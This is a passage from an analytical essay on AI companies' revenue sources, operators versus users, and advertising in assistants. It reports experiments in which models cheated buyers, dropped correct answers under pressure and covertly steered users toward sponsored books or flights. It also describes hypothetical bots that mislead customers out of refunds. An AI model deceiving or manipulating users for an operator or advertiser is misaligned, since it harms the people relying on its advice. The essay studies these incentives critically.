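The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, and from an amendment a week later. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra that draws on the amended filing, more than 11,900 customers each paid at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers paid the other 26%.

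The average large customer therefore paid about $2.2 million and the average small one about $230, so one large customer brought in as much as about 9,500 small ones. A year earlier, there were only 950 large customers (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

OpenAI began the year with about 60% of its revenue from consumers. In August, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that business revenue had overtaken consumer revenue (IT之家, 2026, *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务*). Its president, Greg Brockman, said on November 4 that businesses provided more than half of revenue (吕, 2026, *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备*). Six days later, Friar described the split as half and half (杨, 2026, *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*). These statements are consistent if the business share is just over half.

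OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's at $17.0 billion. If businesses supplied half of OpenAI's revenue and 74% of Anthropic's, they paid about 65% of the total. This estimate is rough because it applies a share measured over twelve months to a single quarter.

### What the revenue figures leave out

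Neither company separates enterprise buyers from operators. Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 by charging customers for the computing they used, but this covers both a bank whose programmers write code with Claude and a shop whose customers never learn they are talking to Claude. The two cases are very different for premise 6 because the programmers can at least complain to the person who signed the contract.

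Another company may also stand between an assistant's developer and the company that chooses the assistant. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue flows through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell competing products.

Consumers supply much of the feedback, so they have more influence than their share of revenue suggests. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in November and just over 100 million subscribers, so most of its users paid nothing, but their ratings can still shape the next model. Businesses supply most of the revenue, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on what business customers send them by default.

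### Why businesses might reward reliable AI

A large company can afford to find out which model is best. If testing several models on its own work costs $50,000 and it has 10,000 employees, the testing costs $5 per employee. Hardly any individual would test models as thoroughly. In Collina and colleagues' selection result, a user evaluates every provider and relies on the best one, which describes a corporate trial period much better than it describes someone downloading an app.

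Companies also pay for many of their AI's mistakes. Say a company uses AI to answer a million customer questions a year, and each wrong answer costs it $30 in staff time and compensation. A model that gets 2% of answers wrong instead of 3% saves the company $300,000 a year, so it should be willing to pay up to 30 cents more per question.

A provider will notice if such a customer leaves. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each. Many customers could also cut their spending quickly, because much of the company's revenue comes without a long-term commitment (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*).

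Large buyers can negotiate as well. Franzen advises them to settle which systems an AI agent may access, which decisions need a person's approval and who bears the losses. The last point is still legally uncertain, and Anthropic has warned investors that contractual limits on liability may not hold up. A buyer that spends $10 million a year can ask for audit results and a promise of notice before the model changes, but a small shop will usually have to accept the standard terms.

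Ordinary users may benefit from what companies demand without doing anything themselves. Providers sell closely related models to businesses and consumers, so if banks insist on fewer invented facts, someone at home asking about a pension may get fewer too.

### What businesses look for

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 corporate technology chiefs in 2025 and found that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability in choosing a model. The firm, which invests in AI companies, attributed this to growing confidence in the models. If most models seem accurate enough, buyers will choose based on something else, much as Kawamura and Barclay found with human partners.

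Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, writes that Anthropic's filing presents Claude's written rules on safety and honesty, along with the lower cost of the company's newest model, as reasons businesses choose Claude. A company selling shares would want investors to believe this. The filing also lists fabricated answers, changing usage limits and the retirement of older models among the problems businesses face.

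Spending has mostly followed performance and price. In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to Ramp payments data cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Anthropic's revenue growth then slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) blames a period when its models were weaker relative to competitors'. Mowshowitz also mentions problems with data retention, the only cause given that concerns trust. This is a commentator's judgment, since no one has published a breakdown of why customers held back.

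OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the same quarter, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes this to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and agents that automate work. Sacra reports that companies often use both providers and move work between them as new releases change which model is better at a task.

Businesses care about honesty at least where it is part of an assistant's performance. A coding agent that falsely reports a finished job wastes a programmer's time, which the company pays for. The buying patterns are much weaker evidence of how much businesses value honesty toward people outside the company.

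Some operators leave for reasons unrelated to a model's behavior. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software to lawyers, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

### American companies and Chinese open-weight models

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs found that startups and large companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. The chairs' examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

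The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to develop American alternatives. Their purpose is political, but their account of why companies choose the models fits the other evidence on price. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, gave a similar account in October 2025, saying the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap.

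Companies can reduce some of the risk by choosing where a model is hosted. Sacra notes that American hosting firms such as Fireworks offer the Chinese model Kimi K3 on servers in the United States and keep none of the data. This controls where the data goes, but it doesn't show how the model will behave in situations nobody has tested.

Whether an operator can modify a model may matter more to users than the model's country of origin. An operator that rents a model has to accept whatever protections the provider trained into it, and the provider can close its account. If it downloads a model instead, it can train the protections out, and the developer can't switch off the copy. Open weights also have advantages for users, since a hospital can keep its patients' records in the building and a tester can examine a model that won't change the next week. But they give every operator an alternative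 if a provider's rules become inconvenient.

### A service bot that discourages refunds

Suppose a retailer has its service bot mislead customers to talk them out of refunds. The average refund is $40, and a customer who later realizes they were misled shops elsewhere, which costs the retailer $200 in future profit. Misleading customers is then profitable as long as fewer than one in five (40/200) find out. In general, if each avoided refund saves *s* and losing a customer costs *L*, it is profitable as long as the share who find out is below *s*/*L*.

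A retailer in this position can test its bot carefully and still choose one that cheats its customers. The retailer loses money when the bot promises a refund that isn't owed, so it has reason to fix that mistake. But when the bot wrongly denies a $40 refund and the customer believes it, the retailer keeps the $40, and its tests could easily count the denial as a success.

A shopper using a retailer's chatbot chose the retailer, not the chatbot, and probably doesn't know whose model it runs on. Even a shopper who catches the chatbot lying can punish only the retailer.

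The law can shift some of the cost back to the company. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip, and the tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. This kind of liability worked well in Erlei's and Dulleck and colleagues' experiments. But Moffatt had kept a screenshot and was willing to bring a case over a few hundred dollars, and most people with a $40 claim won't keep evidence or bring a case.

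### A workplace assistant that reports on staff

Suppose an employer gives 1,000 people an AI assistant and has it flag anyone who seems likely to quit. Fifty of them plan to leave. The assistant flags 80% of those 50 and 10% of the other 950, which comes to 40 correct flags and 95 false ones. About 70% of the people it flags have no plans to leave.

The employer might be satisfied with this because it learns about most of the departures in advance, while the 95 others are the ones harmed if their managers pass them over for a promotion. The employer has little reason to pay for more accurate answers, though unlike the buyer of the refund bot, it doesn't profit from the wrong ones.

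Employees are like client fish with only one cleaning station. They could use a personal account on their own phone, but many employers forbid that for work, with good reason if the work is confidential. They can still use partner control, such as complaining or organizing. German works councils, for instance, have a legal right to a say in technology that can monitor staff.

Monitoring isn't always against employees' interests. A bank may have to keep records of what its traders write, and a hospital needs to know whether someone has pasted patient files into the wrong tool. Most employees would probably accept such checks if they knew about them.

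### How providers rank operators and users

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for what their models should do when an operator and a user want different things.

Through 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec set out a chain of command that put OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, with faithfulness as the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within firm limits set by OpenAI, and people's instructions are ordinarily the clearest evidence of what they value. In the case of the refund bot, though, the retailer and the shopper want different things, so a bot that is faithful to one will disappoint the other. The shopper's protection therefore has to come from OpenAI's limits and the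 value of honesty.

OpenAI has openly promised less to people who use its models through another company. In 2025 versions of the Model Spec, it committed to being transparent with ChatGPT's own users about the important rules behind the model's behavior. It encouraged outside developers and workplace account administrators to do the same, but did not require it.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, as published in January 2026, also generally gives operators more trust than users. It compares an operator to a relatively trusted employer, whose reasonable instructions Claude should follow without asking for reasons. Operators may limit what Claude does for users, but they may not turn it against users' basic interests. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should:

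- tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere
- give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk
- never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks
- refuse to deceive users or manipulate them against their own interests
- refuse to take part in illegal acts against users, such as unauthorized data collection or breaches of consumer law

Applied to the two examples, these rules would probably work out as follows:

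| Instruction from the retailer or employer | Under Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|
| Offer store credit first, and explain refunds if the customer asks | Allowed |
| Don't discuss refunds | Allowed, if the bot tells customers it can't help with them |
| Say that a faulty item can't be returned when it can | Not allowed |
| Keep records of staff conversations for managers | Allowed where it is legal |
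| Tell staff that nobody reads their conversations when managers do | Not allowed |

The rules thus forbid the lie but allow enough friction to make some customers give up. The rules protect employees even less. An employer can export the conversations and give them to a second AI system to analyze. The employer is that system's user, and the employees are only people mentioned in a document.

Anthropic also says that the constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialized models don't fully fit it.

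### Do models keep to these rules?

Providers have a commercial reason to test whether users can override an operator, because operators would not build on a model that any user could persuade to give away goods. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), OpenAI researchers trained a model to give an operator's instructions priority over conflicting ones from users, and counted it as a success when the model kept to the operator's instructions. Providers have less commercial reason to test whether an operator can make a model act against its users' interests, because those users mostly aren't the provider's customers.

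Some of the experiments described earlier amount to such a test, although their designers had other aims. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated buyers when Erlei told it to maximize a seller's earnings, but that model dates from 2024, before the constitution. Naveed and Fain found that written instructions were enough to make a 2026 model, GPT-5.4-mini, abandon correct answers under pressure. Any operator can write instructions like these, and one that wanted satisfied customers might do so without meaning harm.

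Neither experiment included an explicit instruction to lie. A model might well refuse such an instruction but still mislead people when doing so would serve a goal the operator gave it, such as higher earnings or happier users. A realistic test of the refund bot would therefore have to include an instruction such as "keep refund costs low" as well as an order to deny valid claims.

Outsiders could check operators more easily if they knew which model a bot runs on. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that can prove cryptographically that an answer came from a particular model. Anthropic has no plans to deploy it, and such a proof wouldn't reveal the operator's instructions.

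When an operator breaks the rules, the provider has to decide whether to give up a paying customer. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be violating its policies or commercial terms. The estimate covers all kinds of violations, many of which may not have involved mistreating users. But a provider that cuts off a retailer for lying about refunds loses the retailer's payments to protect shoppers who were paying the provider nothing.

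## Advertisers as paying customers

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing for it. Since February 2026, advertisers have been paying OpenAI to reach them. Free users can leave as easily as subscribers, but premise 6 requires the users who choose an assistant to be the customers who pay for it, and here the advertisers pay.

### Users as an audience

In a two-sided market, a business serves two groups, and at least one of them cares how many people are in the other. A free newspaper, for example, serves readers, who pay nothing, and shops, which buy advertising space to reach those readers. If the readers left, the shops would leave too, so the publisher can't ignore the readers. But an advertiser can pay enough to make up for losing a few of them.

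Each free user brings in very little revenue. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's ads were earning at a rate of $2 billion a year before the holiday season. That is about $1.70 a year for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users, compared with $240 from a subscriber on the $20-a-month plan. Not everyone sees ads, so those who do bring in more than $1.70 on average, but dozens of them are probably still needed to match one subscriber.

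Whether a provider earns its money from ads or subscriptions affects when a biased recommendation is profitable. Suppose a mattress company offers a provider 50 cents each time its assistant recommends the company's mattress over a better one. For every 1,000 users who get this advice, the provider collects $500, but 30 users realize what happened and leave. If each of the 30 would have brought in another $4 from ads, the provider loses $120 and still gains $380 overall. If each would have paid another $200 in subscription fees, it loses $6,000, for a net loss of $5,500.

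As with the retailer's refund bot, the bias is profitable as long as few enough people find out and leave: less than 12.5% of free users ($0.50/$4) or 0.25% of subscribers ($0.50/$200). The provider therefore has much less reason to be honest with free users, even if they spot bias as well as subscribers do. Press coverage could change the result by driving away people who never saw the recommendation.

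### When ads are worth showing

A provider can also show ads openly, which annoys some users and may drive away future subscribers. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models this choice for services such as ChatGPT and AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Google's search results.

Each time a free user asks something, the provider answers with or without an ad, at the same computing cost. The user then either reads the answer or turns to an alternative, such as a rival assistant. An ad earns money only if the user reads the answer, and seeing more ads makes the user less likely to stay. An ad-free answer earns nothing immediately but makes the user more likely to stay and eventually subscribe.

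The main result is a cutoff rule. The provider should show an ad only if

*R* × *P* ≥ *β* × (*W*<sub>free</sub> − *W*<sub>ad</sub>).

Here *R* is what the ad earns if the user reads the answer, and *P* is the chance that the user does. *W*<sub>free</sub> and *W*<sub>ad</sub> are what the provider can expect to earn from this user in future after each kind of answer, and *β* is a number below 1 that discounts later income.

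Suppose a subscriber brings in $10 a month after computing costs and never leaves, and *β* is 0.95 per month. The subscription is worth 10 / (1 − 0.95) = $200. If an ad-free answer raises the chance of a subscription by 0.02 percentage points, that increase is worth about 4 cents, so an ad is worth showing only if it is expected to earn more than that.

Zhang and colleagues find that the most profitable policy shows more ads on profitable questions and fewer to people who strongly dislike them. In a simulation with 500 users and 20 periods, always showing ads brought in more money early on but left the provider with fewer users and subscribers. Always avoiding ads produced the most subscribers but gave up too much early income, so a mix of the two earned the most. Better outside alternatives also push the provider toward ad-free answers, which lends some support to the argument that user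 choice disciplines providers.

Several assumptions weaken that conclusion. In the main model, subscribers stay forever, but by Faisal's account of the card data, only about 45% of new OpenAI subscribers are still paying after a year. At that rate, the $200 subscription in the example is worth about $90 and the ad-free answer is worth less than 2 cents, so the 3-cent ad becomes worth showing. There is still a cutoff in the appendix version of the model, where subscribers can leave, but this example suggests that it can move a long way toward ads.

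The model also has only one provider, facing an alternative that never reacts, whereas real rivals might add ads of their own. The result about competition assumes that as the alternatives improve, ad-free answers gain long-term value relative to answers with ads, which is a large part of what needs to be shown. The main model also assumes that seeing ads makes people more likely to subscribe, but an appendix assumes the opposite.

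Users in the model leave because ads bother them. They presumably wouldn't leave over a recommendation they didn't know was paid for, so competition could reduce visible ads without reducing hidden bias.

In Zhang and colleagues' model, providers show more ads when they care less about the future. On December 6, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) described a report that OpenAI wants its staff to focus on short-term revenue instead of user growth. If the report is right, the model predicts that OpenAI will show more ads.

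### Which assistants carry ads

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026, for logged-in adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads don't influence answers, that each ad is labeled and visually separate, and that advertisers can't see conversations. During the test, OpenAI did not show ads near discussions of health, mental health or politics, or to users it believed were under 18. Free users could turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages.

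Other companies have taken different approaches. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) collected their official positions as of May, and *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) describes how some of them use conversations:

| Assistant | Advertising |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labeled ads below answers on the free and Go plans |
| Google's AI Overviews | Ads chosen using both the question and the generated answer |
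| Microsoft Copilot | Ads in formats designed for Copilot, matched to the conversation |
| Meta AI | Conversations may influence the ads people see on Meta's other services |
| Claude | None |

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all describe ads that are separate from the answer. None has announced that it sells mentions within the answer's text.

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), OpenAI also uses one system to write the reply and another to look for ads. The ad system uses a language model that reads the conversation and suggests candidate ads. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, adds that the ad system runs auctions.

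This separation makes it harder for an advertiser to buy a more favorable answer, but the provider can still have an incentive to let ad revenue influence its assistant. A provider comparing several candidate models could release the one whose users stay longest and see the most ads (see "Optimizing assistants for approval and engagement"). Outsiders would struggle to detect this. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* objects that users can't check whether OpenAI has subtly adjusted answers to favor a product, because they have no access to its training data or methods.

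OpenAI's ad business has grown quickly. By October 21, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Annualized ad revenue, meaning recent income scaled to a full year, was $1 billion at the end of August. It was $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on November 30, though that figure may reflect a brief holiday peak. The whole company's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), so ads supplied between 4% and 6% of revenue. OpenAI still depends far more on subscribers and business customers.

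Information about users' reactions comes mainly from OpenAI, which reported in March that ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that people rarely dismissed them. At the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) said that the company's measures of trust had remained strong. Neither announcement gives the figures. Stable trust is good news if ads don't affect the answers, but trust could also remain stable if ads did affect them and users couldn't tell.

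The current arrangement may also change. OpenAI plans to explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with users. Reports differ on what it promised subscribers. PPC Land's *ChatGPT opens ads to 700M users* says the Plus and Pro plans will stay ad-free, while *ChatGPT Shows Ads* says OpenAI promised to always offer some ad-free plan but left open the possibility of ads on other paid ones.

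### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic pledges in *Claude is a space to think* that Claude will remain ad-free. Users won't see sponsored links next to their conversations, advertisers won't influence Claude's responses, and Claude won't include product placements that users didn't ask for.

Anthropic gives the example of someone who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into causes such as stress or habits, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic adds that even ads kept separate from the assistant's answers would reward the company for longer conversations, though the most useful conversation may be short. It also argues that advertising tends to expand once a company has built revenue targets around it.

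Refusing ads is commercially convenient for Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from large business customers. If Claude had 100 million free users and ads earned $1.70 a year from each, the total would be $170 million, or about half a percent of Anthropic's revenue. The refusal is also good publicity. Zhang and colleagues cite a Reuters report that Anthropic bought Super Bowl commercials to attack OpenAI for selling ads in ChatGPT.

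A pledge that costs so little is weak evidence that Anthropic would put users first when doing so was expensive. But the low cost also gives the company little reason to break the pledge, at least while businesses provide most of its revenue. Anthropic has left open the possibility of changing the policy, saying it will be transparent about why if it needs to revisit it. Salvi and colleagues, whose experiments on sponsored recommendations follow, note that major companies now experimenting with sponsored content had previously called ads in chatbots "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

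### Experiments with sponsored recommendations

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a real Kindle catalog. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. The others talked to a chatbot, which either listed sponsored books first with neutral descriptions or tried to persuade people to choose them.

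The detection score below is the share of the books participants named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuades, with warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
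| Chatbot persuades but hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choice would have produced 20%, so persuasion had a very large effect and a good position on the page had little. This supports keeping ads separate from answers, as OpenAI promises to do, because the danger is much greater if the assistant itself argues for the product.

Only 22.3% of people reported any bias when the chatbot persuaded openly, and 14.6% when it hid its intent. If a fifth of that 14.6% left, the provider would lose about 3% of the users it persuaded covertly, as in the mattress example. In that example, bias was profitable with free users but not with subscribers.

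The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from chance. The true reduction could be as large as 12 points, by a rough calculation from their margins of error. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with about 1,500 people, found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent did make it less persuasive. Salvi's participants also received a warning, so the two results may differ only in how much disclosure helped. Either way, users who see a label must still do most of the work of resisting persuasion themselves.

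The book experiment doesn't show that persuasion left people worse off. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average as good as the others. Participants were about as willing to keep their book instead of taking a dollar whether or not the chatbot had persuaded them. When they learned which books were sponsored, that willingness fell by about 5 points in the persuasion groups. Real sponsors may be most eager to pay for recommendations when people would otherwise choose a competing product.

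*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a gentle instruction to favor a sponsored flight was enough to get most of 23 models to recommend it, even though it cost about twice as much as the alternative. The 2026 paper repeated the test on 12 models and tried ways for users to resist the bias. The most effective was a short request for a table, which cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open models and to zero in two OpenAI models. A table probably helps by putting the prices side by side, but people who don't suspect bias have no particular reason to ask for one.

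All of these models followed instructions from researchers playing the part of a business, so the results don't show that any provider does this in its own app, but they do show that instructions can be enough to make a model do it. Salvi and colleagues used five models, including Claude Opus 4.5, and found no significant difference in how persuasive they were. Anthropic's refusal to put ads in its own product therefore doesn't guarantee neutral advice from a shop's assistant built on Claude (see "Companies that choose assistants for other people").

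### What happened with search engines

*Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* (Battelle, 2026) suggests that OpenAI hopes to repeat Google's success with advertising. Google's founders warned in 1998 that search engines funded by ads would be biased toward advertisers. Several early search engines sold places in their results, and in 2002 the US Federal Trade Commission urged the industry to disclose this clearly.

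Google sold ads too, but it labeled them and kept them apart from its unpaid results, and it won most of the market. This fits the idea that users reward honesty. But Google's results were also better, which could explain its success even if users didn't care about honest labels.

Search engines kept paid results formally separate from unpaid ones, but the labels later became less clear. In 2013 the commission wrote to search companies that users were finding it harder to tell the two apart. It also sent the letter to Google's competitors, so competition had evidently not kept the distinction obvious.

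Hidden promotion may be less harmful in search than in conversation. In Salvi's experiment, hardly anyone detected the promoted books on the search page, but people chose them only slightly more often than chance. People compare the results themselves on a search page, whereas an assistant can compare products for them and explain why one is best.

### Access for people who can't pay

The main argument for advertising is that it lets people use assistants they couldn't otherwise afford. A $20 monthly subscription would take a fifteenth of the income of someone who earns $300 a month. OpenAI says ads pay for better free and low-cost service and help keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week.

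ChatGPT had a free version for more than three years before it had ads, so basic access doesn't depend on them. Anthropic also offers a free version of Claude and says it may add cheaper plans and regional prices. But free versions have usage limits, and advertising can pay for raising them. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) found that people preferred an ad-supported plan as a compromise between a restricted free plan and a full subscription.

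In the model in *Monetizing Intelligence*, advertising makes some users of fully ad-supported plans better off than they would be if the provider sold only subscriptions. Users of partly ad-supported and ad-free plans are worse off, because the provider changes quality and prices across all its plans.

People who can't pay are likely to see the most ads. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a provider gives someone ad-free answers partly in the hope that they will subscribe. If they never will, the provider's only reason to limit ads is the risk of driving them away.

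But advertising also gives free users some influence over the provider. A free user who will never subscribe uses computing power and, without ads, brings in no revenue, so the provider may even save money when they leave. If the provider earns a little from showing them ads, it loses that income when they leave. This gives it a reason to keep them satisfied, though not necessarily to be honest about things they can't check.
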